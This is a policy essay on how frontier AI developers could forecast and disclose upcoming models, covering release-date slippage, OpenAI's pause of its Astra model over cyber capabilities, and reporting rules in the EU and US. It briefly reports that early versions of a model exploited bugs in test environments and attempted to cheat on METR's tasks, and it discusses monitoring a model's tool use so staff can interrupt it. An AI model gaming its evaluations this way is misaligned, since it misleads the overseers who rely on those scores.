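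*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a tougher test, in which researchers fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Their forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. They also compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one that rises indefinitely. The two often fit the first 200 steps almost equally well, so the team could not have known at that point which one each run would follow. The run trained only on mathematics then stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

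Developers also change the training recipe because of what they learn during development, as the K2 Team did with its smallest model. They can post-train the same base model again months later and release a much better model. Users can also get better results from a model by letting it reason for longer, which doesn't add to its training compute.

Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that while pre-training drove progress, regulators could roughly estimate from a model's inputs how big an advance it would be, and prepare for it. Caputo expected reasoning models to make such estimates less reliable. A roadmap that gives only pre-training compute would therefore be accurate but not very informative. Developers would help more by stating how much compute they are putting into reinforcement learning and on what kinds of task.

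### Dangerous capabilities

Safety frameworks usually depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is harder to predict than an average score. A model can improve steadily and cross the threshold between one test and the next, and deciding whether it has crossed takes judgement. For example, OpenAI's "critical" cyber threshold covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. No single benchmark can show whether a model meets this threshold, so OpenAI relies on expert assessments as well as test results.

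van Adrichem and colleagues hope their method will help safety teams anticipate dangerous capabilities, and for some tests it might. But truncating or masking a solution requires somebody to have written one. Nobody has a worked solution to a flaw that nobody has found.

A developer can give a useful warning without predicting which model will reach a capability threshold, or when. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the "high" threshold in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. The following month it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as having reached that threshold. In December 2025 it similarly assumed that each new model could reach "high" in cyber. Both warnings gave outsiders time to prepare.

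That warning, however, extended only to "high", one level below "critical". OpenAI had rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol at "high". On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" for Astra, based on evaluations from the previous few days.

### Release dates

The table covers 13 well-known announcements from 2024 to 2026, chosen because the company or its chief executive publicly named a coming model and usually said something about timing. If the target was a period, the deadline is its last day, and any release within the period counts as zero slip.

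| Model | Announced | Target | Outcome | Slip in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | June 20, 2024 | By the end of 2024 | November 4, 2024 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | June 20, 2024 | By the end of 2024 | Never released | Cancelled |
| Grok 2 | July 2024 | August 2024 | August 13, 2024 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | July 2024 | End of 2024 | February 17, 2025 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, general release | December 11, 2024 | January 2025 | February 5, 2025 | 5 |
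| o3-mini | December 20, 2024 | End of January 2025 | January 31, 2025 | 0 |
| o3 | December 20, 2024 | Shortly after o3-mini | April 16, 2025 | No deadline |
| GPT-4.5 | February 12, 2025 | "Weeks" | February 27, 2025 | No deadline |
| GPT-5 | February 12, 2025 | "Months" | August 7, 2025 | No deadline |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 5, 2025 | None; still in training | Not out when Meta introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 | No deadline |
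| OpenAI's open-weight model | June 10, 2025 | Summer 2025 | August 5, 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 5 | August 2025 | End of 2025 | Still in training in January 2026 | Late |
| GPT-6 Astra | Week of August 31, 2026 | "Soon" | Limited release on September 3, 2026 | No deadline |

Eight of these had a checkable deadline. Their median delay is 2.5 days, counting Grok 5 and the cancelled Opus among the longest delays. GPT-4.5 did arrive within weeks, and GPT-5 within months. If both are also counted as on time, the median falls to zero.

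This makes developers look better at forecasting than they are. Four of the eight deadlines were less than four months away when the company set them. It met three of those and missed the fourth by five days. The other four were nearly five months away or more, and the company met only the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Eight cases are too few to measure the effect, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies mostly announce dates for models that are nearly finished.

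Loose deadlines also hide delays. In October 2024 Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Haiku would be out that month. It came out four days into November, which still met the original, looser target. Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025, the second time for more safety tests, and it still came out that summer. o3, which OpenAI cancelled and then revived, came out 75 days after o3-mini. GPT-5, which was due in "months", took 176 days.

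A company can also meet a date by releasing a weaker model or testing less, so punctuality is poor evidence that it knew what it was building. The sample is biased too, because famous cancellations like Claude 3.5 Opus are easy to find, and the many models that companies release without announcing them first cannot appear in it.

### When a safety finding overturns the plan

A developer's plans can change quickly for reasons other than ordinary engineering delays, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026. In July, the company discovered a compromise of its research infrastructure that also affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down a training service on July 20 and soon restored a more limited version, but its teams had to rework their experiments to fit the new restrictions.

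During the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, other research continued, some of it under new controls. OpenAI says that between July 20 and August 6 it used most of the computing assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models to test security and safety improvements.

The evidence about Astra came next, and OpenAI paused all internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model with tools, so that staff could interrupt risky activity. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

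In the week after August 7, Astra's compute fell by 59.2% while that of other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset most of the loss, leaving the total only about 2% lower, so the other models must already have had roughly three times Astra's share. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Still, a roadmap for August would have been nearly right about OpenAI's total compute but badly wrong about Astra's.

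OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while staff first ran smaller experiments to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. Monitoring had also come to require significant compute, roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. A developer that had planned its compute in June would not have budgeted for this monitoring.

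A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI told the US government about the delay voluntarily. Axios wrote that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risks.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement about it, on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Astra was the first model OpenAI formally rated "critical". Because the release date had been unclear, outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

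OpenAI could probably slow down more easily because it had not promised anyone a date. A developer whose customers expect a release in a particular week has a reason to interpret ambiguous test results favorably. This is a reason to attach safety conditions to any date in a roadmap, so that a delay for further testing counts as following the plan.

### Twelve, six and one month before release

Twelve months ahead, the developer may not have started the main training run. It can responsibly state a range for the compute, roughly when the run will start, which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it intends to build. A precise forecast of the loss would benefit few people other than competitors. Benchmark forecasts at this stage should be wide ranges, and the developer should say whether they allow for post-training. For dangerous capabilities, it is enough to state a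 planning assumption, such as that the company will prepare as though the model will reach "high" in biology. The developer should avoid naming a release month. If it must discuss timing, it could give a six-month window and the probability that it will release the model within that window.

Six months before release, many developers will have started or even finished pre-training, so they can replace some estimates with measurements and narrow their benchmark ranges. They can also say how much compute they have set aside for reinforcement learning and which areas it will focus on. If they have tested an early version, they can estimate the probability that the model will cross each safety threshold. It is reasonable for a developer to name a target quarter for release, provided it lists what would lead it to delay.

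One month before release, the developer has a nearly final model. It can publish scores marked as preliminary, say which outside groups are testing the model and which safeguards are working, and give a target week for release. But safety results can still change the plan, as they did with Astra four weeks before its release.

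## Reporting plans to regulators

A developer that won't publish a twelve-month forecast could still give one to a government in confidence. This would be worthwhile only if officials could make good use of the forecast before the model came out.

### What officials could do with early notice

The simplest use of a reported plan is to schedule testers. A government institute that evaluates a model needs people who know about biology or hacking, sometimes with security clearances, and it may have to build new tests. To plan, it needs a rough date and a list of subjects, which a developer can usually supply months ahead. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. An institute that learns of each model only when it is finished will struggle to keep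 up with one such company, let alone four or five.

To warn defenders, officials need to know what a model might be able to do. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* gives an example in which a company discovers during development that its model can find and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems. The company tells a government coordinator, who assesses the report and passes it on towards the companies and agencies that can act. The model in this example already exists, but a company could start the process earlier by reporting a planning assumption, such as OpenAI's in December 2025 that each new model might reach "High" cybersecurity capability. With that warning, a hospital could clear its backlog of ordinary updates and a bank could replace its oldest systems, although neither could patch flaws that nobody had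 found yet.

People drafting rules need the earliest notice because rules take the longest to write, but they need the least detail. They mostly need to know how capable models across the industry will be in a year or two, and one company's release date hardly matters to them. In 2023, GovAI suggested that the UK government share what it learned from developers with standards bodies, regulators and national security advisers.

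### Training run reports

That suggestion was part of a plan by Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone for frontier developers to give the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report" on each major new model. Reporting would have been voluntary and limited to models that used an unusually large amount of compute or had unusually general abilities.

Half of the report would cover capabilities. The developer would describe the model's intended uses and how well it expected the model to perform in each. It would list every evaluation it had run, with results, including tests for cyber-offence, weapon design and the ability to spread copies of itself. It would also name the testers and the safeguards in place during testing. The other half would cover compute: the number of operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, how they were networked, where they were and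 who provided them.

Developers would file increasingly complete reports before training, during training, before deployment and after it. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the government to have at least a month's notice before training and another month's notice before deployment. A month is little time to write rules, but training takes time too, so testers would hear about a model several months before its release. A short notice period also gives competitors less time to exploit a leak.

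GovAI argued that the UK government still needed the reports, even though labs had just promised it early access to their models. It gave three reasons: the government lacked the expertise to run some of the tests itself, officials cannot learn a model's training compute by using the model, and access comes only after training.

The plan called for one policy manager and two technical experts, which looks far too few now. If five labs each released a model every 49 days, they would file about 37 pre-deployment reports a year, not counting any filed during training. Some of these reports would be short, since several releases can share a base model, but three people could not study them all closely.

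Only a few trusted officials would see the unredacted reports. The government and the labs would agree a protocol for who else could see each piece of information, similar to the colour-coded one that the US cybersecurity agency uses.

A company that must report every test may run fewer of them, because a lab with forty alarming results would look worse than one that had run five easy tests. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that the government promise to use the results only in certain ways, and perhaps protect companies from liability. That might reassure a company worried about lawsuits, though it would leave anyone the model harmed worse off. It would do little for a company worried that a bad result would delay its launch. It would probably be better for the government to set a minimum list of tests, so that regulators would notice a missing result, and to run the most important tests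 itself.

### The Commerce Department's proposal

The United States came closest to making such reports compulsory in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2024).

The rule would have covered any company conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planning to do so within six months. It would also have covered anyone acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would complete a 10^26-operation run in under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at 40% of it the run would take 29 days.

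A covered company would have sent the Bureau a notice every quarter, on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15, listing what it planned for the following six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to reply. The questions had to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they were secured
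- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour
- anything else relevant to safety or national security

Companies would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

Having officials question a company about its plans deals fairly well with boilerplate. A company can fill a public document with generalities about responsible development, but it is harder to be vague with an official who asks how many tests it plans and when, and who can ask again a week later. This works only if the official knows what to ask.

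Reporting would also have taken companies little time. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time.

Under the quarterly schedule, however, a company could start a training run before it had to report it. If a company decided on January 20 to start a run on March 1, its next notice would be due on April 15, six weeks after training began. A rule that also required notice within, say, two weeks of a decision would have required the company to report the run by February 3.

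The Bureau's stated purpose was to ensure that military suppliers would have enough safe and reliable models, because its authority came from the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial capacity. The Act also bars the government from publishing the answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defence.

Reports that an agency is legally barred from publishing can still be stolen. Under the proposed rule, companies would have sent their quarterly notices by email, and the Bureau was still asking the public how it should collect and store the more sensitive answers. A US government review board found in 2024 that hackers linked to China had broken into the email account of the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, the year before. A notice that a large training run will happen within six months would be modestly useful to a spy, but a description of how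 the company guards its model's weights would be very useful. An agency could reasonably accept the notice by email, but it should read the description on the company's premises or keep it on a separate, secure system.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalized the rule. But the Bureau had already collected some of this information through a compulsory survey sent to companies in January 2024. Leading developers have therefore told the US government about planned training before, and no technical obstacle prevents them from doing it again.

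### The European duty to notify

The EU has a rule of this kind in force. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or it becomes known that it will.

That second trigger can require a provider to give notice before its model crosses the threshold. The Act's explanatory recitals note that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate compute in advance, so a provider can know before training ends that a model will cross it. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said it expected providers to estimate total training compute before a large pre-training run begins. The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, and the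 Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

The notice only has to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which is usually the amount of compute. Article 52 does not require a release date, expected capabilities or planned safeguards. A provider can argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it would then have to say more about what the model can do.

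The threshold is also low by today's standards. Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many models will cross it by the end of 2028 implies that the Commission could receive dozens of notices a year, many about models well behind the frontier. The Commission would need a way to tell which notices deserve attention.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to a roadmap. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Measure 1.1 of that chapter requires each company's safety framework to define tiers of risk. The company must also estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It must justify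 this estimate and explain its assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies.

By early summer 2026, OpenAI's models had reached "High" in cyber, so the measure would have called for an estimate of when one would reach "Critical". Evidence that Astra might have done so arrived on August 7. Even an estimated 10% chance of this happening in 2026 would have given the Commission reason to prepare.

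Developers' published safety frameworks mostly give no dates for when their models are expected to reach capability thresholds. The versions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released in 2025 define the thresholds in detail but don't date them. Anthropic comes closest when it calls automated research plausible as soon as early 2027, although "plausible" might mean a 10% or a 50% chance. OpenAI's March 2028 target for an autonomous researcher, though only a goal, also implies a view about when its models will reach a threshold for self-improvement.

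The companies may still have complied with the Code. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a much fuller version of the framework than the public sees, and that version may include the estimates. The AI Office could clarify this by publishing how many signatories have supplied a dated estimate, without revealing the dates.

Boilerplate is a bigger danger here than in the Commerce proposal. A company could write that it expects to reach the next tier "between six months and five years from now, subject to considerable uncertainty", which would satisfy a lenient reader but be too vague to be useful. The AI Office could instead ask for the probability of reaching each tier within 6, 12 and 24 months. It could then compare those estimates with what happened, and would soon learn which companies' estimates are reliable.

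### What the American states ask

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to frontier developers and use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonized and in effect a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

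Under these laws, a newcomer becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run. The Illinois law covers anyone who trains a frontier model or starts training one, as American Legal Blogger (2026) explains. California's law counts the compute a developer intends to use as well as what it has already used.

The duties mostly concern existing models, and none of the three laws requires a company to announce a planned training run. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The framework covers how the company intends to treat its future models, but not what those models are. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries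 of their assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months. The summaries are the part of SB 53 most likely to reveal something about an unreleased model, but they only cover models that already exist.

Reporting plans to regulators fits the purpose of SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as generating evidence about AI's risks to inform later policies. Plans would be evidence, but less reliable than test results or incident reports.

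SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's law and the first part of the Illinois law, including its protections for whistleblowers, take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which the other two laws do not (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits and the duty to publish a framework start on January 1, 2028. An auditor could check whether a company kept its framework's promises about handling new models, which is probably the closest any state comes to enforcing a plan.

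### The executive order and its secret framework

The federal government has instead directed officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Trump signed the directive, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on their cyber ability, as measured by a classified benchmark.

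Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development belongs in the category. It can also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Because partners often get a model before the public does, officials can see it earlier than they would if the period were tied to public release. The order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing of new models.

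According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed up to 90 days for review, and some in the industry wanted 14. With 49 days between releases, a 90-day period would usually have left the government reviewing two models from the same company at once. The 30-day period still takes up about three fifths of that gap. Earlier notice of upcoming models would let officials spend those days testing instead of preparing.

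It is hard to judge how the framework works in practice because the government has kept it secret. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that company representatives went to Washington on August 4 to review a draft, which the White House had no plans to publish. "We can't have secret, voluntary rules," wrote Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. The White House finalized the framework that month but had still not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force formally adopted a charter in October.

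There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a developer could otherwise train its model to look harmless on it. There seems to be much less reason to keep the public from knowing what a company has to hand over or what happens after a bad result. Without those details, a hospital can't tell whether the government would warn it about a dangerous model.

### One planned model under each rule

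Suppose a developer that sells in Europe and the United States settles on a design with 400 billion active parameters (the ones the model uses for any given token) and plans to train it on 30 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, and in about twice as many operations when training works out how to adjust it. That makes six in all. Here

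$$C \approx 6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The pre-training run is more than seven times over the EU threshold and 28% below the one in the American state laws. But the state laws also count later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Another 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 39% of the pre-training compute, would bring the total to the 10^26 threshold. Few developers would have used so large a share for reinforcement learning in early 2025, but many might in 2027.

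In this example, the company approves the plan on January 4, 2027, trains the model from March 1 to May 29, gives it to trusted partners on August 1 and releases it to everyone on September 1. The second column of the table is for a model that gets little further training. The third is for one that gets 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Total of about 7.2 × 10^25 | Total of 1.12 × 10^26 |
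|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice due by January 18 | The same |
| Commerce proposal, had it become final | None for this run | Perhaps a notice on January 15 |
| California and New York laws | No release report for this model | Developer covered from March 1 at the latest; report due by September 1 |
| Illinois law | None for this model | Developer covered from March 1 at the latest; audits and framework duty start in 2028 |
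| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access from July 2, if the model's cyber skills qualify | The same |

The Commerce proposal set its threshold for a single training run and did not clearly explain whether a company should add up successive training stages.

At a steady pace, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP around March 13, after about 4.2 trillion tokens. If the notice period started only then, the notice would be due on March 27. Because the period starts when the company knows the run will pass the threshold, the Commission learns of the run almost ten weeks earlier, six weeks before training starts.

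The example also shows that compute is a poor measure of danger. The two versions of the model share the same pre-training, and the extra reinforcement learning might be what makes one of them good at hacking. The American states' rules would treat the two differently only because 10^26 lies between their compute totals. A smaller model with the same training in hacking could stay below every threshold in the table. In a May letter to the administration, *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the government should choose which developers to review instead of which models, because a system's abilities depend on the combination of its base model, the software around it and the compute it uses.

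The executive order avoids this problem by testing cyber ability directly, but officials cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet. A government that wants both early warning and accuracy needs to use compute or the developer's identity to decide who must report plans, then test each model's capabilities once it has been built.

### What Congress is considering

Several federal proposals would build on the state laws or replace them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing models, a basis in law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft could also override all three state laws. The Institute for Security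 and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses one frontier developer's proposal from around the same time, which asks Congress to write the state rules into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI, including its ability to measure how far AI is improving itself.

In July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to any company that has "trained, or initiated training of" a model above the 10^26 threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Like the state laws, it would therefore cover a company once training had begun. The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the bill text in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Larger developers, defined by their AI spending, would face additional duties.

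The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Another bill before the U.S. Congress, H.R. 8094, would let regulators accept a system card as meeting some or all of its disclosure requirements. That would save companies paperwork, but a system card comes too late to replace a plan.

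The most forward-looking recent proposal covers developers' research rather than named models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) would have developers report confidentially every quarter on how far AI has taken over that research and how well humans oversee it, and report any material change within four business days. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered the idea in October, as the White House task force led by Jay Clayton worked out how the government should deal with developers.

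The government could use such reports to judge how soon to expect surprises, though not to learn what the next model will be. A company whose AI agents now do most of its experiments may produce its next model much faster than its last. The four-day rule would also fix the weakness of quarterly reporting, provided the government defined "material" narrowly enough that companies didn't report every new tool.

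### Notice or approval before training

All the measures so far let a company train a model before or while it answers questions about it. Some people want the government to be able to refuse permission. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. In April 2024 four senators, including Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, outlined a milder scheme in which a developer would notify an oversight body before a frontier training run but would need a licence only to deploy the model.

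That year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill regulating developers of the largest models. Before training such a model, they would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely, but they would not have needed anyone's permission. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

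The argument for regulators acting before training is that a review at release comes too late to prevent theft of the weights or an accident during internal use. Advance notice may not help much if nobody has the power to act on it.

Nobody knows before training how capable a model will be. A regulator asked to license a training run of 10^26 operations would have to guess from the run's size and the company's last model. It might refuse safe projects, or it might approve nearly everything, making the licence an expensive formality that gave the model official endorsement. Each month of delay would also leave very expensive chips idle, so companies would lobby hard for weak standards.

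At that stage, a regulator could judge other things quite well, such as the security of the data centre, the list of planned tests and the results that would make the company stop. This suggests that the regulator should base its approval on the precautions and not on the model's predicted abilities. A better time for a second check might be just before a large reinforcement learning run, when the developer has a base model it can test. OpenAI did something like this voluntarily in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned run. But developers change their post-training recipes constantly, and requiring a regulator to approve each change would halt the work.

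The United States may have drifted towards requiring government approval for model releases without passing a law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the White House framework is voluntary only in name. Recent events lend this some support. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. This gives developers a strong reason to take part in the framework, but also a reason to be careful about what they disclose. Officials who can block a release under unpublished rules might treat an honest forecast of dangerous abilities as grounds for doing so.

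The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a company's training, deployment or internal use of a model, according to a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. This would be much less demanding for a regulator than licensing every run, because the regulator could wait for evidence of danger before acting. But Commerce would need to know that a run was under way, and roughly what it was for, in time to stop it. The quarterly notices that the department proposed in 2024 would have given it at least that information about most large runs.

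## What researchers and the public gain from advance notice

Outside researchers, hospitals and voters can't order developers to report their plans, as a government can, so they have to rely on what developers choose to tell them. A few months' notice would help some of them a great deal, but others would gain little unless they could also use the model.

### How an evaluator prepares

Suppose a group that tests models for dangerous abilities hears in March that a developer hopes to release a model in the autumn and expects it to be much better at biology than the last one. The group starts by choosing threat models, accounts of who might use the model to cause harm and how. A novice and a trained virologist would need different help from the model, so each calls for different tests. Without this notice, the group would have to guess which subject mattered or spread its effort over all of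 them.

The group then has to build tests that are hard enough. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, because one that starts at 80% leaves little room to show progress. Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-Bench, suggests aiming for "-200%", a test so hard that models could triple their ability and still score zero. That is poor advice for a safety test, because a score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to the dangerous level. The group needs questions both below and above that level, and a developer's forecast of its next model's scores would help it choose them.

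*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that many people can write and check easy or medium questions, but those are the first to become useless as models improve. Harder questions need experts, who are few and usually have other jobs, so the group will want to book them in the spring.

Finally, the group has to arrange computing capacity. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but uses free access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The developer therefore has to set aside capacity too.

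Evaluators are already having trouble keeping up. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long a person would take) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts at cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably, if it counted them as successes. Leaving out those attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It relied partly on scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

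If METR had known in April, say, that early versions of the model exploited bugs in their test environments, it would have had time to look for such bugs in its own. Earlier notice of the release date would not have stopped the cheating. *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) quotes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as saying that the organization is "struggling to build benchmarks fast enough".

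Evaluators can do some of this preparation without a roadmap. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended existing trends to judge the risks from further development. Anyone can assume that the next model will be somewhat better at most things, but a trend won't show that a developer has focused most of its reinforcement learning on hacking or moved a release forward by a month.

### How long evaluators get

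Evaluators seldom publish how long they took to build a test, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that three weeks or less is usually too short to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests.

Testers often have little time to examine a model before launch. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was sometimes giving testers less than a week, after allowing six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside testers have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. For comparison, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses four developers' internal models, covers a one-month window that ended on March 16, and METR published it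 in May.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Testing GPT-4 before its 2023 release | Six months |
| METR's assessment of four developers | One month, then about two more to publication |
| The EU Code of Practice's minimum for most evaluations | 20 business days |
| Designing a new evaluation method | Usually more than three weeks |
| Outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One week |
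| Testing some OpenAI models in 2025 | Less than a week |

A developer could close much of this gap by announcing models earlier, without lengthening the testing window. If an evaluator needs ten weeks to build and check a hard test and one week to run it, it has to hear about the model eleven weeks before release but needs access only for the final week. One leading lab's releases came a median of 49 days apart, so at that pace the notice would have to arrive before the previous model was out.

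Giving notice also burdens the developer less than giving access. Charnock and colleagues point out that during a long testing window, the developer's staff have to oversee the evaluators, the release may slip, and the model may change so much that the evaluators test something different from what customers get. Telling evaluators which subjects to prepare for causes none of these problems. But notice can't replace access, and one week is still too short to repeat a test that goes wrong.

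Late notice can also weaken a legal duty. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU Code requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators. It makes exceptions for models already shown to be comparably safe and for companies that can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. A developer that starts looking a week before launch may well find all the evaluators busy, and could then claim the second exception. The AI Office should count early notice as part of a reasonable effort.

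METR's published list of evaluations suggests that cooperation with developers helps evaluators publish sooner. METR produced 12 of its 15 reports in partnership with developers, and those on GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 have the same dates as the models' releases. The other three cover Chinese models and were done without the companies' involvement. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and METR's report followed on March 5. METR may have started late, but it could hardly have published on release day without DeepSeek's help.

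Assessments on fixed dates are another way to avoid the problem. METR did not tie its four-company exercise to any release, and it lists a second one for August to October 2026. It could book staff for both without knowing which models it would assess. But the companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn from the first exercise without the public finding out.

### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

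People who defend computer systems need more than a forecast because they have to find and fix specific flaws. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 is the best recent example of a developer giving them a head start. Willison (2026) wrote on launch day that the restriction was meant to give the software industry time to prepare.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since announcement |
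|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders | 0 |
| May 22 | It reports first results from about 50 partners | 45 |
| June 2 | It extends the programme to about 150 more organizations | 56 |
| June 9 | It releases Claude Fable 5 to the public | 63 |

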